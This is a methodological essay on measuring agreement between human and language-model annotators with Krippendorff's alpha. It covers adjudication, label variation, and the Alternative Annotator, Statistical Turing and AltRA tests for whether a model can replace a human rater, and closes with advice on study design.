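Results in medical research are similar. *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention* compared the labels of trained students with those of a model fine-tuned on such labels. They differed on 15% of the test messages. An expert reviewed these messages and found that only the students were wrong in 39% of them, only the model in 55%, and both in 6%, so the students were more accurate by about two percentage points over the whole test set. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* compared models with a human consensus on how many other illnesses patients had. Model and consensus differed on about a quarter of the records, and in roughly a third of those the model had correctly identified an illness that the consensus had missed or misclassified.

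The review procedure can favour one side. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unsupported claims in news summaries from two datasets. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the dataset label did not all agree.

| Who contradicted the dataset label | Reviewers sided with the models, first dataset | Reviewers sided with the models, second dataset |
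|---|---|---|
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

Gemini appears far more reliable than GPT-5 Mini, but when each model stood alone, Gemini had nearly always found a fault in the summary and GPT-5 Mini had nearly always found none. The reviewers decided there was a fault in 107 of the 141 cases, whoever had reported it. They could see the dataset label and the models' reasons, including the exact words a model had marked as faulty, which probably made a reported fault more persuasive. If they still disagreed after discussion, a vote of five labels decided the case, and two of those labels came from the models.

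Hiding the labels from the reviewers avoids this problem. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* used blinded adjudication to set its reference answers for data extracted from medical studies. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert who had not seen the crowd workers' labels judged whether 120 TikTok items were anti-immigrant. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of the items and with a Qwen model on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen, the model had applied the label and the expert had not. Some of these were ambiguous comments that the model took to be about immigrants, although nothing in the text indicated this. In this case, the model's low agreement with people correctly indicated that it was the worse rater.

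### Estimating accuracy without trusted labels

If no expert is available, a researcher can try to estimate each rater's accuracy from the ratings alone. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known method in 1979. In the formal statement given in *AGORA* (2026), each item has a hidden true class, and each rater has a confusion matrix with the probability of every label for every true class. The method looks for the values that make the observed ratings most likely. In practice it usually works like this:

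1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guess to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate how probable each true label is for each item, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing any right answers, but the two-label cases above show how it can work. When mistakes are independent, the alpha of each pair is a product of two terms, one for each rater. With two people, A and B, and a model M that is right with probability m, the people's terms cancel:

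(2m − 1)² = (alpha of A and M) × (alpha of B and M) / (alpha of A and B)

In the first case, alpha is 0.54 between the model and each person, and 0.36 between the two people. Multiplying the model's two alphas and dividing by the third gives 0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36 = 0.81. This is the square of 2m − 1, where m is the model's accuracy, so 2m − 1 is 0.9 and m is 95%, which matches the model's true accuracy in this case. The same calculation gives 80% for each person. This method needs at least three raters and assumes that they are right more often than not.

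Now suppose the people all make the same 15 mistakes and the model makes none. The people's alpha with each other is 1.00, and each has an alpha of 0.70 with the model. The formula gives 0.70 × 0.70 / 1.00 = 0.49, so 2m − 1 is 0.7 and the model appears to be right 85% of the time, while the people appear to be right 100% of the time. In fact, the model is right 100% of the time and the people 85%. Adding more items would not help, because the method cannot distinguish agreement on correct answers from agreement on shared mistakes.

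Hossain and colleagues note that language models may break the assumption of independence. When Kohli applied Dawid and Skene's method to the nine models described earlier, the method did worse than a majority vote on one of four datasets. On three of the four, the best single model did better than every method of combining the models.

Some shared mistakes come from hard items. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, four of a model's eight errors were on notes that at least one of two human reviewers also got wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, GLAD, that estimates each item's difficulty and each rater's ability. GLAD helps when a hard item makes everyone less certain, but not when an item leads everyone to the same wrong answer.

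Labels that divide a continuous quality into classes cause another problem. *AGORA* treats Dawid and Skene's model as misspecified for such labels, because an item near the boundary between two classes does not behave like a typical member of either.

These methods are still useful when the raters are numerous, varied and independent, as crowd workers may be, but few projects use them. Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found such a method reported for only three datasets. Most of the datasets with a reported method for settling disagreements used a majority vote. For a small panel of people and one model, a modest sample of items with trusted labels provides better evidence than these methods.

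### When more than one label is right

The calculations so far assume that each item has one right label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this assumption for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. In another of Plank's examples, someone is asked if everything is all right and answers, "I'm just mad at my agent," which people can reasonably take as a yes or a no.

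Plank calls such differences "human label variation", because "disagreement" suggests that at most one of the views can be correct. In earlier work that Plank cites, Aroyo and Welty argued that differences between raters reveal a range of reasonable interpretations. On this view, a majority vote throws away information. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, that proportion is the result, and recording only "offensive" leaves out the 40% who don't.

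This view doesn't make every label correct. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate variation. For each of 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed, four people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they gave. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as a mistake only if everyone who had given it to that item no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it.

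Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the labels and reasons that their own writers rejected were removed, and to 0.69 when the other raters' verdicts determined what was removed. The last figure somewhat exaggerates the effect of removing mistakes, because removing what most of the other raters reject also removes legitimate minority readings. Even after that removal, the items averaged 1.28 labels each. Part of the original disagreement was error and part was not, and the original alpha of 0.35 could not show how much was error.

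The boundary between the two is open to dispute. In one item, raters judged whether the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents implied that an insert could cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction and later rejected that answer, but two of the others accepted it.

Chew and colleagues used the same data to test whether the task has one shared truth or a separate truth for each rater. Their method estimates how much the acceptance of a label depends on the item, the person who gave the label, the person judging it, and the pairing of those two people. If the items matter most, the raters are probably aiming at one truth and finding some items hard, but if stable differences between people matter most, they probably hold different views of what is right.

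Chew and colleagues conclude that separate truths fit this task better, but the evidence is mixed. The variance was 1.16 for the judge, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pair and 0.02 for the person who gave the label. The large figure for judges may only mean that some judges were stricter than others. By their own description, a task with separate truths should have much larger effects for labellers and pairs than for items, but here those effects were much smaller. With only four raters, none of these figures is precise. They also acknowledge that a pair may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

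#### What a fall and a rise mean for contested items

Suppose everyone gives the same label on 70 of 100 items. On the other 30, people split 60 to 40, and both labels are defensible. Half of these contested items lean each way, and the expected disagreement D_e is 0.5. Two people differ on 0.3 × 0.48 = 14.4% of the items, so human-only alpha is 0.71. Three models join a panel of three people. The models are all right on the clear items and differ only in how they treat the contested ones.

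| Label the model gives to contested items | Disagreement with each person | Mixed-panel alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common one | 12.0% | 0.74 |
| Each label as often as people do | 14.4% | 0.71 |
| Always the less common one | 18.0% | 0.68 |

None of these models has made a mistake. Alpha falls to 0.68 because the third model gives the less common label, and rises to 0.74 because the first gives the majority label more consistently than people do. A researcher who wants to represent the whole range of opinion should prefer the second model, which leaves alpha unchanged. But an unchanged alpha is weak evidence that a model represents that range, because a model that always followed the majority and also got two or three clear items wrong would leave alpha at about 0.71 too. Comparing the share of people who choose each label with the share of model runs that produce it is a better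 test. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent work which found that model labels only partly reproduce the pattern of human disagreement.

The usual reply is that most studies need one label per item. A political scientist counting hostile speeches has to count each speech or leave it out. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) accept part of this, even though they argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that researchers should preserve variation as an end in itself, particularly in the data developers use to teach models what people prefer. They concede that some decisions must be single and binding, and give the example of a court, which issues one ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions beside it.

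A study can do the same by using one label in its main analysis and keeping the individual labels. In that analysis, the majority label, or the one chosen by an explicit tie-breaking rule, counts as correct by convention. The first model in the table is then the best of the three, and the rise in alpha correctly indicates this. The same change in alpha can therefore be good or bad, depending on what the study needs.

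A mismatch can still be the model's error when meaning is contested. Klie and colleagues observe that a wrong label is often easy to recognise even when nobody can name the one true label. A reviewer can therefore go through the model's mismatches and judge whether each label is defensible, without deciding which is best.

### Whose labels should be the standard

Researchers have good reasons to keep human labels as the standard. The concept usually comes from people, and a codebook rarely records everything its author meant by that concept. Careful procedures also improve human labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* expects labels that people have settled through discussion to be closer to the truth than independent ones, and uses them as its benchmark for models. Also, if a single model misreads a category, the error affects the whole collection rather than only the items one person labelled.

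The opposing view is that human labels are evidence and have no automatic precedence. Nakamura and colleagues argue that when a model and a person differ, either may be wrong, or both readings may be defensible. The expert reviews support this, since models were right in a substantial share of the disputes. Discussion among people does not remove every error either. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used two trained evaluators for each article and an expert to settle their differences, yet roughly a third of the audited "data sharing" labels needed correction, mainly because people had understood the definition differently.

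A model can agree with people as well as they agree with one another because it shares their mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues are therefore less convincing when they also argue that similar levels of agreement leave little reason to prefer careful human labels on quality. Their evidence about quality is indirect, as they acknowledge.

Much of this dispute disappears once researchers specify what their labels are meant to represent. Karjus distinguishes between models that should imitate an expert, imitate a particular group, or reproduce a range of views. If the question is whether readers find a comment offensive, the readers' answers are the fact being measured, and a model that differs from most of them is wrong even if its label can be defended. A lower human–model alpha then counts directly against the model, provided the raters are typical of those readers. If the question is whether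 a summary contradicts an article, all the raters can be wrong, so their labels are only evidence, and someone has to check the disputed items against the article.

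## Testing whether a model can take a human rater's place

A researcher who accepts human labels as the standard still has to decide whether a model is good enough to replace a human rater. Suppose replacing one rater with a model lowers alpha from 0.70 to 0.68. The drop may be due to chance in which items were sampled, or it may be real but too small to matter.

An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for this decision because it only tests whether the two alphas differ at all. In a small study, both alphas are imprecise, so the difference will usually not be significant even if the model is poor. In a very large study, a difference too small to matter can be significant. A rule that allows the model whenever the difference is not significant would therefore be easiest to satisfy by rating very few items.

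### Equivalence and non-inferiority

The usual remedy is to state in advance the largest acceptable change, called the margin, and require evidence that the true change is smaller. A small or noisy study then fails the test because it can't provide that evidence.

An equivalence test must rule out both a fall and a rise as large as the margin, while a non-inferiority test rules out only the fall. The standard equivalence method runs a one-sided test against each. Both tests must be significant at the 5% level, so the larger p-value must be below 0.05. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

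The next table applies the three kinds of test to invented studies with a margin of 0.05.

| Items | Change in alpha | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 | No significant difference | Fail | Fail |
| 2,000 | −0.02 | −0.036 to −0.004 | Significant difference | Pass | Pass |
| 2,000 | +0.08 | 0.064 to 0.096 | Significant difference | Fail | Pass |

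The third model makes the panel more consistent. That is welcome if the study needs one good label per item, so non-inferiority is the better test in that case. If the labels should reflect how much people normally vary, a model that makes them more uniform is a poor substitute for a human rater, and equivalence is the better test.

Failing either test does not show that the model is worse than a person. The 50-item study, for example, fails because it has too little data to decide.

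Whether a model passes depends on the margin as well as the data, and the same margin can be strict for a small panel but meaningless for a large one. The pair formula implies that replacing one of h people with a random labeler lowers alpha by roughly 2/h of its value. If alpha starts at 0.70, it falls by 0.47 in a panel of three but only 0.035 in a panel of forty. With a margin of 0.05, random labels would pass in the larger panel.

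### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each person separately:

1. Hold out one person. For each item that person rated, find the share of the other people who gave the same label as the person, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if the person's share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
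3. Average the points over the items. The two averages are the advantage probabilities of the model and the person.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's average is higher than the person's average minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people against whom the model's test succeeded. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

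For numerical scores, the distance from the other people's scores replaces the share of matching labels.

The correction in step 5 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. It allows for tests that depend on one another, as these do because each person's ratings are also used to judge everyone else. With three people, the model passes only if two of its p-values are at most 0.018 or all three are at most 0.027.

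Ties cancel out in step 4, so only the items on which one side is strictly closer to the other people affect the result. Suppose that on 100 items the held-out person is closer on 12, the model is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. The person's average is 0.92 and the model's is 0.88, a gap of 0.04. With ε at 0.10 the p-value is 0.09, so the model does not win, but raising ε to 0.15 lowers the p-value to 0.008 and the model wins.

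Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts, because a model saves more money when it replaces someone expensive. This is a reasonable way to account for cost, but it makes the test most lenient where human skill is likely to matter most. With ε at 0.20 and 200 items, an expert can be closer to the other experts on, say, 25 more items than the model is and still lose to it. A smaller ε is better for readers who care about quality rather than savings.

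#### Results on ten datasets

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. On SummEval, where experts graded summaries, models passed only when the prompt included four labelled examples. On MT-Bench, where experts compared two conversations, no model passed with any prompt. This may be partly due to too little data, since MT-Bench had 120 items with about two ratings each.

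Success also varied within a task, which a single overall pass would hide. On pictures of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features related to colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items and at least three people. In their resampling, the best model on most datasets began to pass with fewer than 100 items when ε was 0.20, and with roughly 100 to 150 when ε was 0.10.

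#### A weakness with rare labels

The test uses raw agreement, which makes it unreliable when one label is rare. Suppose three people each mark 10 of 100 texts positive. All three agree on 6 positives, each pair shares one more, and each person has 2 that nobody else chose, so any two people differ on 6 texts. Suppose also that a model labels every text negative.

Whichever of the three people is held out, that person is closer than the model to the other two on the 6 texts that all three marked positive. The model is closer on the 2 texts that only the held-out person marked positive, and the remaining texts are ties. The gap is 0.04 and the p-value with ε at 0.10 is 0.018 in each case, so the model wins against all three people under this test. Its advantage probability is 0.94, although it identified none of the positive texts.

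This can happen whenever the rare label is less common than ε. The person can be strictly closer than such a model only on texts the person marked positive, so the gap cannot exceed the share of texts they marked positive. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, and their results show why it is needed. On SummEval, Mistral's scores correlated less with people's than GPT-4o's did (0.12 compared with 0.54), but Mistral had the higher average advantage probability (0.62 compared with 0.48). They attribute this partly to the imbalance in the scores.

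### The Statistical Turing Test

He and colleagues use alpha instead of raw agreement, and test for equivalence. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the people into two separate groups that rated the same items.
2. Calculate each group's alpha. Multiply the difference by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8 to get the margin.
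3. In one group, substitute the model for each person in turn.
4. Draw many bootstrap samples of items. For each sample, calculate the alpha of the original group and of every group with a replacement.
5. Compare the two average alphas with two one-sided tests.

Setting the margin from the difference between two groups of people is attractive because researchers already tolerate changes up to that size. This method requires at least four people, and He and colleagues ask for at least 80 items.

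In the experiments mentioned earlier, where random labels had a small effect, they used GPT-4o mini on film ratings from MovieLens and on crowd workers' judgements of political statements from PolitiFact, with 100 items from each. They ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin (mean and standard deviation over ten runs) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
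| Human-only alpha | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact, although alpha hardly moved in either case. Random labels failed on both.

Random labels lowered alpha so little because the groups are large and agreement between people was already low. If a random rater lowers alpha by a fraction of 2/h, the expected falls are 0.021 on MovieLens and 0.005 on PolitiFact. The actual falls were somewhat larger, at 0.035 and 0.008, perhaps because random labels also have different frequencies from people's. On PolitiFact, the average margin of 0.034 is four times the fall that random labels caused, so it is too wide to separate a useful model from a useless one.

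#### P-values that depend on the number of bootstrap samples

The test has a second problem, in its standard error. He and colleagues calculate it as

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the bootstrap alphas, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of alphas in the two sets. The researcher chooses those numbers when setting up the software. Drawing more bootstrap samples makes the standard error smaller without adding a single rating.

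Suppose the model changes alpha by 0.01, the margin is 0.03, and the alphas in each set have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 20 alphas in each set, the larger p-value is 0.11. With 50 it is 0.02, and with 500 it is less than one in a million.

The right measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the change in alpha across bootstrap samples. If it is 0.02, the change is one standard error from the margin and the p-value is about 0.16, however many samples the computer draws.

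He and colleagues tried between 50 and 500 bootstrap samples and found that the p-values on MovieLens tended to fall with more samples. They interpret this as greater stability, but the formula would produce the same fall for any model whose average change lies inside the margin. With enough samples, a model passes exactly when its average change lies inside the margin, so the p-value adds nothing to comparing the two directly. The MovieLens result of 0.004 therefore shows little more than that the average change was close to zero for these 100 films.

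The failure on PolitiFact is no more informative. Alpha changed by only 0.002, far less than the average margin of 0.034, so the model should have passed easily. The likely cause is that the margin varied widely between runs. The margin is one group's alpha minus the other's, so it can be near zero or negative, and then almost no model can pass. One or two such runs would be enough to raise the average p-value to 0.155. Random labels had a smaller p-value on PolitiFact than the model did, which would be hard to explain if the test measured similarity to people.

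The evidence is better for a difference in the labels themselves. On PolitiFact, the model's labels stayed near the middle of the scale, while its film ratings were distributed much more like people's.

### The AltRA-Test

Many projects can't meet either test's requirements, because each crowd worker rates only a few items or the dataset doesn't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a non-inferiority test for such data. It needs at least three human ratings per item, from anyone:

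1. Draw a bootstrap sample of items.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human ratings at random.
3. Make a copy of these three ratings and replace one of them, chosen at random, with the model's.
4. Calculate alpha for the human ratings and for the mixed ratings. Subtract the first from the second, and add the margin.
5. Repeat this many times (300 in their experiments on real data) and sort the results. The model passes if the value 5% of the way up the list is above zero.

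The decision comes directly from the spread of the bootstrap results, so extra samples make it steadier without making a pass more likely.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − human-only alpha). If human-only alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed alpha must be convincingly above 0.56. With three ratings per item, the model takes part in two-thirds of the pairs, so if it uses each label as often as people do, the margin lets it differ from a person up to 15% more often than people differ from one another. For larger panels, Omar and colleagues shrink the margin in inverse proportion to the panel size, which keeps this limit at about 15%.

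Because the test uses alpha, it would reject the model that never found a positive text. In that example, replacing one of the three people with the model lowers alpha from 0.67 to 0.30, a drop much larger than the margin of 0.03.

#### Simulations with known answers

To check whether the test leads to good decisions, Omar and colleagues simulated items with a true label and raters who made errors at set rates. A "better" model made fewer errors than the simulated people and a "worse" model made more. The basic setting had four possible labels, 200 items and six people per item.

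Better models passed 98% of the time and worse ones about 1%. With 100 items, better models passed 88% of the time. Tasks with only two labels were harder, and better models passed them 82% of the time with 200 items. The most frequent mistake was passing a model only slightly worse than very error-prone people, which happened in 8% of runs.

At any given rate of wrongly accepted models, the AltRA-Test accepted more of the better models than the Alternative Annotator Test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test. The number of items each person rated made no material difference.

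In another simulation, only the people tended towards a particular wrong label. Better models passed 91% of the time, while worse models passed 2% of the time under the AltRA-Test and 18% under the Alternative Annotator Test. The shared errors here were mild, since half of each person's mistakes were still random. No test based on human agreement can correct for shared mistakes as extensive as those in the previous section's examples.

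An equivalence version of the test needs far more data. A model exactly as accurate as people passed it 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

#### Results on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). In 49 of the 71, the mixed alpha was higher than the human-only alpha. In another four combinations, the mixed alpha was at least as high as the human-only alpha, but the model failed because the result was too uncertain.

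If each model uses its best prompt, the number of passes rises to 95, or 47%. This figure is somewhat inflated because each model had up to five attempts on the same items. Five independent attempts at the 5% level would give an unsuitable model up to a 23% chance of passing at least once. These attempts were not independent, so the true chance is lower, but still above 5%. The best single technique, a majority vote over three prompts, produced 83 passes.

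Passing depended more on the task than on the model. With the step-by-step prompt, every model passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one on hate speech and one on how persuasive an argument is. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allows a check against correct answers. It contains small photographs in ten classes, which people identified correctly 94% of the time. Nine of the 45 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed the test. None of the other 36 passed.

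This is encouraging, but most of the decisions were easy because 33 of the 45 combinations lowered alpha from the human-only value of 0.88 to 0.84 or less. Naming the object in a photograph also has one right answer and produces few shared mistakes, so the check provides little evidence about subjective labels.

#### Restaurant reviews and loneliness

The two most instructive datasets are CEBaB, the restaurant reviews, and a set of texts that three people graded for how lonely the writer seemed. Raters scored both on a five-point scale. The mixed alphas in the table are the highest that any model reached with the step-by-step prompt.

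| | CEBaB | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only alpha | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Lowest mixed alpha within the margin | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Highest mixed alpha | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Approximate human–model alpha | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The last row estimates human–model alpha from the mixed alpha. When a model's rating replaces one of three human ratings, human–model alpha differs from human-only alpha by 3/2 times the change in alpha, provided that expected disagreement stays the same. The estimate is 0.72 + 1.5 × 0.07, or about 0.83, for CEBaB and 0.90 − 1.5 × 0.29, or about 0.47, for the loneliness texts.

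The human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, and the model's agreement with them was roughly half as high. The mixed alpha was still 0.61 because two of the three ratings behind it came from the humans. That value would look respectable on its own, and it is higher than the human-only alpha in many of the other datasets.

Part of the problem may be how the models used the scale. Adding five labelled examples to the plain prompt raised the mixed alpha for all 11 models on the loneliness texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then had the highest value, 0.69, which corresponds to a human–model alpha of about 0.59. This was a large improvement but still clearly too low to pass the test.

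#### When people barely agree

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so a useless model can pass when people hardly agree. Replacing one rating in three with a random label lowers alpha by about two-thirds of its value. That drop is within the margin when human-only alpha is below 0.13.

In the simulations, random labels never passed when human-only alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. They passed in 6% to 12% of runs when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human-only alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets are below this threshold, so a pass on those means little. Most of the five record which of two generated outputs people prefer. Both datasets in the study by He and colleagues would also fall below 0.2.

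#### Groups with different views

The test compares the model with a typical member of the whole pool, so a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. In simulations with two groups that held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it was very accurate by the smaller group's standard.

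The remedy is to run the test separately within each group. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Four models passed when everyone's ratings were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters, and one failed in two more groups.

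These failures were narrow, and a model with a 95% chance of passing each group's test would pass all 13 only about half the time if the tests were independent. Human-only alpha was below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the groups. The result is a good reason to collect more ratings from Latinx raters, but weak evidence that Gemma represents every group better than the other models.

### How the tests compare

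| | Alternative Annotator Test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings needed | At least three identifiable people, each with 30 or more items | Two groups, each with at least two ratings per item | At least three ratings per item, from anyone |
| Recommended items | 50 to 100, or more with a small ε | At least 80 | About 100 |
| Meaning of a pass | The model matches the other people about as well as at least half of the people do | Replacing a person changes alpha by less than two groups of people normally differ | Replacing one rating per item raises disagreement by less than a tenth |
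| Main blind spots | Rare labels | Large panels, unstable margins, p-values that depend on the number of bootstrap samples | Very low human agreement, small groups with different views |

The Alternative Annotator Test, as published, allows each person to rate a different subset of the items. It requires a record of who gave each rating, and enough ratings from each person to test them individually. Omar and colleagues describe the test as requiring the same people to rate every item, which is stricter than the published method.

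On the nine datasets where both could run, the AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same verdict for 68 of 94 combinations of model and dataset. The AltRA-Test accepted 44 combinations and the Alternative Annotator Test 42, but not always the same ones. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, the AltRA-Test accepted nine models and the Alternative Annotator Test none. On DICES-350, the AltRA-Test accepted four and the Alternative Annotator Test nine. Human-only alpha was 0.20 on both datasets, so low agreement alone doesn't explain the reversal, but the number of raters may. In DICES-350, each held-out person is compared with the common view of 122 others, which is stable, while each EPIC text has only five to eight ratings.

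For most studies with three or more ratings per item, the AltRA-Test is the best of the three tests. It corrects for chance, its margin has a clear meaning, and it performed best in simulations, though its own developers ran them. The Alternative Annotator Test is useful when individual raters matter, for instance when the researcher wants to know which of several experts the model could replace. The Statistical Turing Test needs a new standard error and a steadier margin before its p-values are meaningful.

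All three need more than two human ratings per item, and many projects have only two. A researcher on such a project can bootstrap the difference between human–model alpha and human-only alpha and compare the lower end of the interval with a margin chosen in advance. The AltRA-Test's margin becomes 0.15 × (1 − human-only alpha) here. If the two people have an alpha of 0.70, human–model alpha would have to be convincingly above 0.655.

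### An application to student essays

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, published in November 2026, shows how much the result depends on how researchers define success. The study used 631 answers by German students to eight tasks in economics and medicine. Trained people had scored each answer on criteria such as whether it reached a clear conclusion or named the right diagnosis. The researchers tried 15 open-weight models with many prompts and evaluated the results on 103 criteria.

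On 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one person without lowering alpha. On 90 criteria, at least one combination passed the Alternative Annotator Test with ε at 0.15. Both figures are close to 88%, and the study presents them as confirming each other.

The first figure involves no statistical test. It counts a substitution as a success if alpha did not fall, and it takes the best result from many attempts. The researchers made 20,464 substitutions, one for each combination of model, prompt, criterion and replaced person, or about 200 per criterion. Only 14.6% of them avoided a fall in alpha. At that rate, even 20 independent attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success, so one success among 200 is weak evidence that any particular model would work on new answers. The best combination also differed from task to task.

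The second figure does rest on a test, which 42% of the combinations of model, prompt and criterion passed. But it too takes the best of more than 50 attempts per criterion. Most of the criteria are yes-or-no questions, and on many of the medical ones nearly every answer is "no". With ε at 0.15, a model that always answers "no" can pass when "yes" is correct less than 15% of the time. The study also recorded a model's missing ratings as the lowest score, which on these criteria means "no" and so tends to match the human ratings.

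A single disagreement can lower alpha sharply on the same criteria. For one possible diagnosis in the task on circulation problems, the human raters agreed perfectly, and even the best substitution lowered alpha from 1 to 0. If every person answers "no" in every case, a single "yes" from the model is enough to cause this drop. Neither measure is informative about a criterion with almost no positive answers.

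The human scores were also often a weak standard. Only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical criteria met the study's threshold for at least tentatively acceptable alpha. Human-only alpha was below 0.2 on 12 of the 103 criteria. A model can easily replace a person who barely agrees with the other raters, and the study found that models matched people more readily on tasks where human agreement was lower.

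The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call their figures best-case results and recommend checking a model against human scores for each task and criterion before using it. A stronger version of the study would use part of the answers to choose the model and prompt, then test that single choice on the rest.

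## Planning and reporting a study with human and model raters

Some flaws in an agreement study are easy to prevent before rating starts but can't be fixed afterwards. If only one person rates an item, no calculation can show how much people would have agreed on it. Nobody can reproduce a model's labels without a record of which version produced them. The first decision is who rates which items.

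### Three ways to spend 600 human ratings

Suppose three people, A, B and C, can each rate 200 items. They could all rate the same 200. They could work in pairs, with A and B rating 100 items, A and C another 100, and B and C a third 100. Or all three could rate the same 60 items and then split another 420 evenly. The model rates every item under each plan, because its labels cost little.

The table shows how precise the results would be with two equally common labels, assuming that people differ from one another on 10% of items and the model differs from each person on 15%. It also assumes that when three people split, the model matches the majority two-thirds of the time. Each ± figure is half the width of a 95% interval.

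| Plan | Items | Human ratings per item | Human-only alpha | Human–model alpha | Gap, on items with two or more human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates everything | 200 | 3 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| Rotating pairs | 300 | 2 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| Small overlap | 480 | 3 on 60 items, 1 on the rest | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.15 |

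The first two plans are almost equally precise, although the first has 600 pairs of human ratings and the second only 300. Three pairs on one item give less information than three pairs on three different items. If D is the rate at which people differ, the variance of D_o is D(1 − 1.5D)/300 when everyone rates every item and D(1 − D)/300 with rotating pairs.

When all three people rate every item, the researcher can compare them directly, take a majority label, and run the AltRA-Test, which needs three ratings per item. Rotating pairs cover more of the material, but each pair rates different items, so if one person's ratings look odd, the items may be the reason. The small overlap gives the most items a human label and estimates human–model alpha well, but its human benchmark is based on only 60 shared items, so the study would usually miss a real gap of 0.10.

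A study meant to judge the model should therefore use one of the first two plans. The third suits a project that mainly needs many labelled items. Any plan should assign items to raters at random and spread the overlap items through each person's list, so that people don't rate them all in the first hour, when they are most careful. Larger projects can rotate raters too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* reproduces a description by Haber and colleagues of a project in which 14 people labelled 15,000 online comments, with three people labelling each comment.

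### The target and the test items

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises researchers to decide beforehand how much agreement their analysis needs, and to stop improving the prompt once they reach it. The guide also separates exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it. The final figure should come from items that were not used to choose the prompt.

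The guide recommends a test set with a balanced mix of labels, so that common labels don't dominate the evaluation. This helps in finding errors on rare labels, but it changes the expected disagreement, D_e, so alpha from a balanced set does not describe agreement on material in which one label is rare. Researchers should calculate alpha from a random sample, and can use extra examples of the rare label in a separate check.

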